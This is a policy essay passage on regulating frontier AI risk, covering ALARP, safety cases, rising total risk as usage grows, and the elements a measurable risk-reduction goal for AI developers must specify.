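*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a paper about safety cases, proposes ALARP as a way to ease this problem. It argues that whoever is responsible for a risk might still deploy a system if the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators have used safety cases since 1965.

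This describes how engineers deal with severe but finite harms, but it doesn't work for an infinite harm, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Giving the harm a finite value doesn't help much either. At about $10.4 million a life, the figure implied by American nuclear rules, eight billion lives are worth about $83 quadrillion. A 1 in a million yearly chance of losing them has an expected cost of $83 billion a year. If a developer had to spend up to 10 times the value of a reduction in risk, it would have to spend up to about $416 billion a year to halve that chance, so in practice the rule would forbid the model.

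ALARP can still help a developer choose between safeguards. If one measure cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in a million for $10 million, and another cuts it by 1 in 10 million for the same price, the first provides ten times as much risk reduction per dollar, whatever value the developer assigns to the loss. But this comparison can't determine how much to spend on safety or whether to build the model at all. Those decisions need another rule, such as a maximum acceptable probability of extinction.

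### Who decides what is reasonable

Safety engineers expect the "risk owner", usually the company, to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. An AI developer would therefore be judging its own safeguards with billions of dollars at stake. British law deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Inspectors also rely on good practice in the industry, but frontier AI has few agreed standards.

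A duty to keep reducing risk could require each developer to adopt any effective safeguard that a competitor already uses, unless it could show why that safeguard would not work for its own models. Stelling and colleagues found that even the company with the best safety policy could learn a lot from the others, so this rule could bring large improvements. But it would not require any developer to be the first to adopt a safeguard, so it would keep reducing risk only if at least one developer kept inventing new ones.

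A safety case would give a regulator something to inspect. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises most existing proposals for AI safety cases for concentrating on tests just before release. In aviation, it notes, engineers call a plane safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, not only because it didn't crash in tests. An AI developer would likewise record which safeguards it had considered at each stage, from choosing training data to retiring the model, and why it had rejected some of them. If it had decided against filtering its data, the regulator could ask to see the calculations behind that decision.

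The paper also warns about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that people fill in to justify a decision they have already made. Besides better documents, preventing this requires the regulator to have staff who understand the models well enough to suggest a safeguard that the developer left out.

### Safer models but more of them

Each model can become safer while the total risk rises. Suppose that every year a developer halves the share of dangerous requests that get through its safeguards, but the number of dangerous requests triples. The number that get through rises by half each year, reaching 7.6 times its original level after five years. The harm would grow even faster if each new model could also do more damage.

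*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of the same effect across the industry when companies judge marginal risk against a shifting baseline. A minimisation goal avoids this within one company if it covers the total risk from all its models. If use triples, the share of requests that get through must fall by two-thirds to keep the total from rising. No single company can control the industry's total, so a regulator would have to divide the reduction among companies or tighten every company's goal when new competitors arrived.

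### What a usable goal must state

*When Is a Goal Rational?* (2005), by the philosophers Karin Edvardsson and Sven Ove Hansson, offers a way to tell useful goals from slogans. People set goals to guide and motivate action, so a goal should help to bring about what it describes. To do that, it should be precise, evaluable (people can check progress), approachable (people can get closer to it) and motivating. A goal can be approachable even if nobody will ever reach it. For example, every country can reduce road deaths, even if none ever eliminates them.

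The goal "minimise the risk from AI" fails at least the first two tests. A goal for AI would have to specify five things to pass all four tests. The examples in the table are invented.

| The goal must state | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | To be precise | Dangerous answers per year from all the developer's models, weighted by severity |
| Baseline | To make progress measurable | Outside testers' estimate for 2026 |
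| Rate | To be precise and approachable | 30 per cent less each year, unless the developer shows that every remaining measure would cost grossly too much |
| Judge | To make the result credible | A regulator that can test the models with and without safeguards |
| Consequence | To motivate | No new customers for restricted capabilities until the developer catches up |

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which asked members for the "ongoing reduction" of pollution, had none of the last four. The PFOA programme had a quantity, a baseline, a rate and public reports. Anthropic's roadmap sets dates for its goals, but the company suffers little more than embarrassment if it misses them.

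The rate is the hardest part to choose. If use triples in a year, a 30 per cent cut in the total requires the developer to cut the share of dangerous requests that get through by 77 per cent. OpenAI made a slightly larger cut between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, as measured by its own cybersecurity test, so the rate is plausible, but few developers could make such a cut every year. The exception for excessive cost would therefore matter a great deal, and using it would again require estimating the risk.

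A company that expects its 2026 performance to be the baseline for the duty has an incentive to postpone improvements until 2027. The EPA's PFOA programme avoided this by using a past baseline, but that gave companies credit for cuts they had already made. AI regulators can have old models retested with new tests if developers are required to keep copies, an option the EPA lacked because a factory's past emissions can't be measured again.
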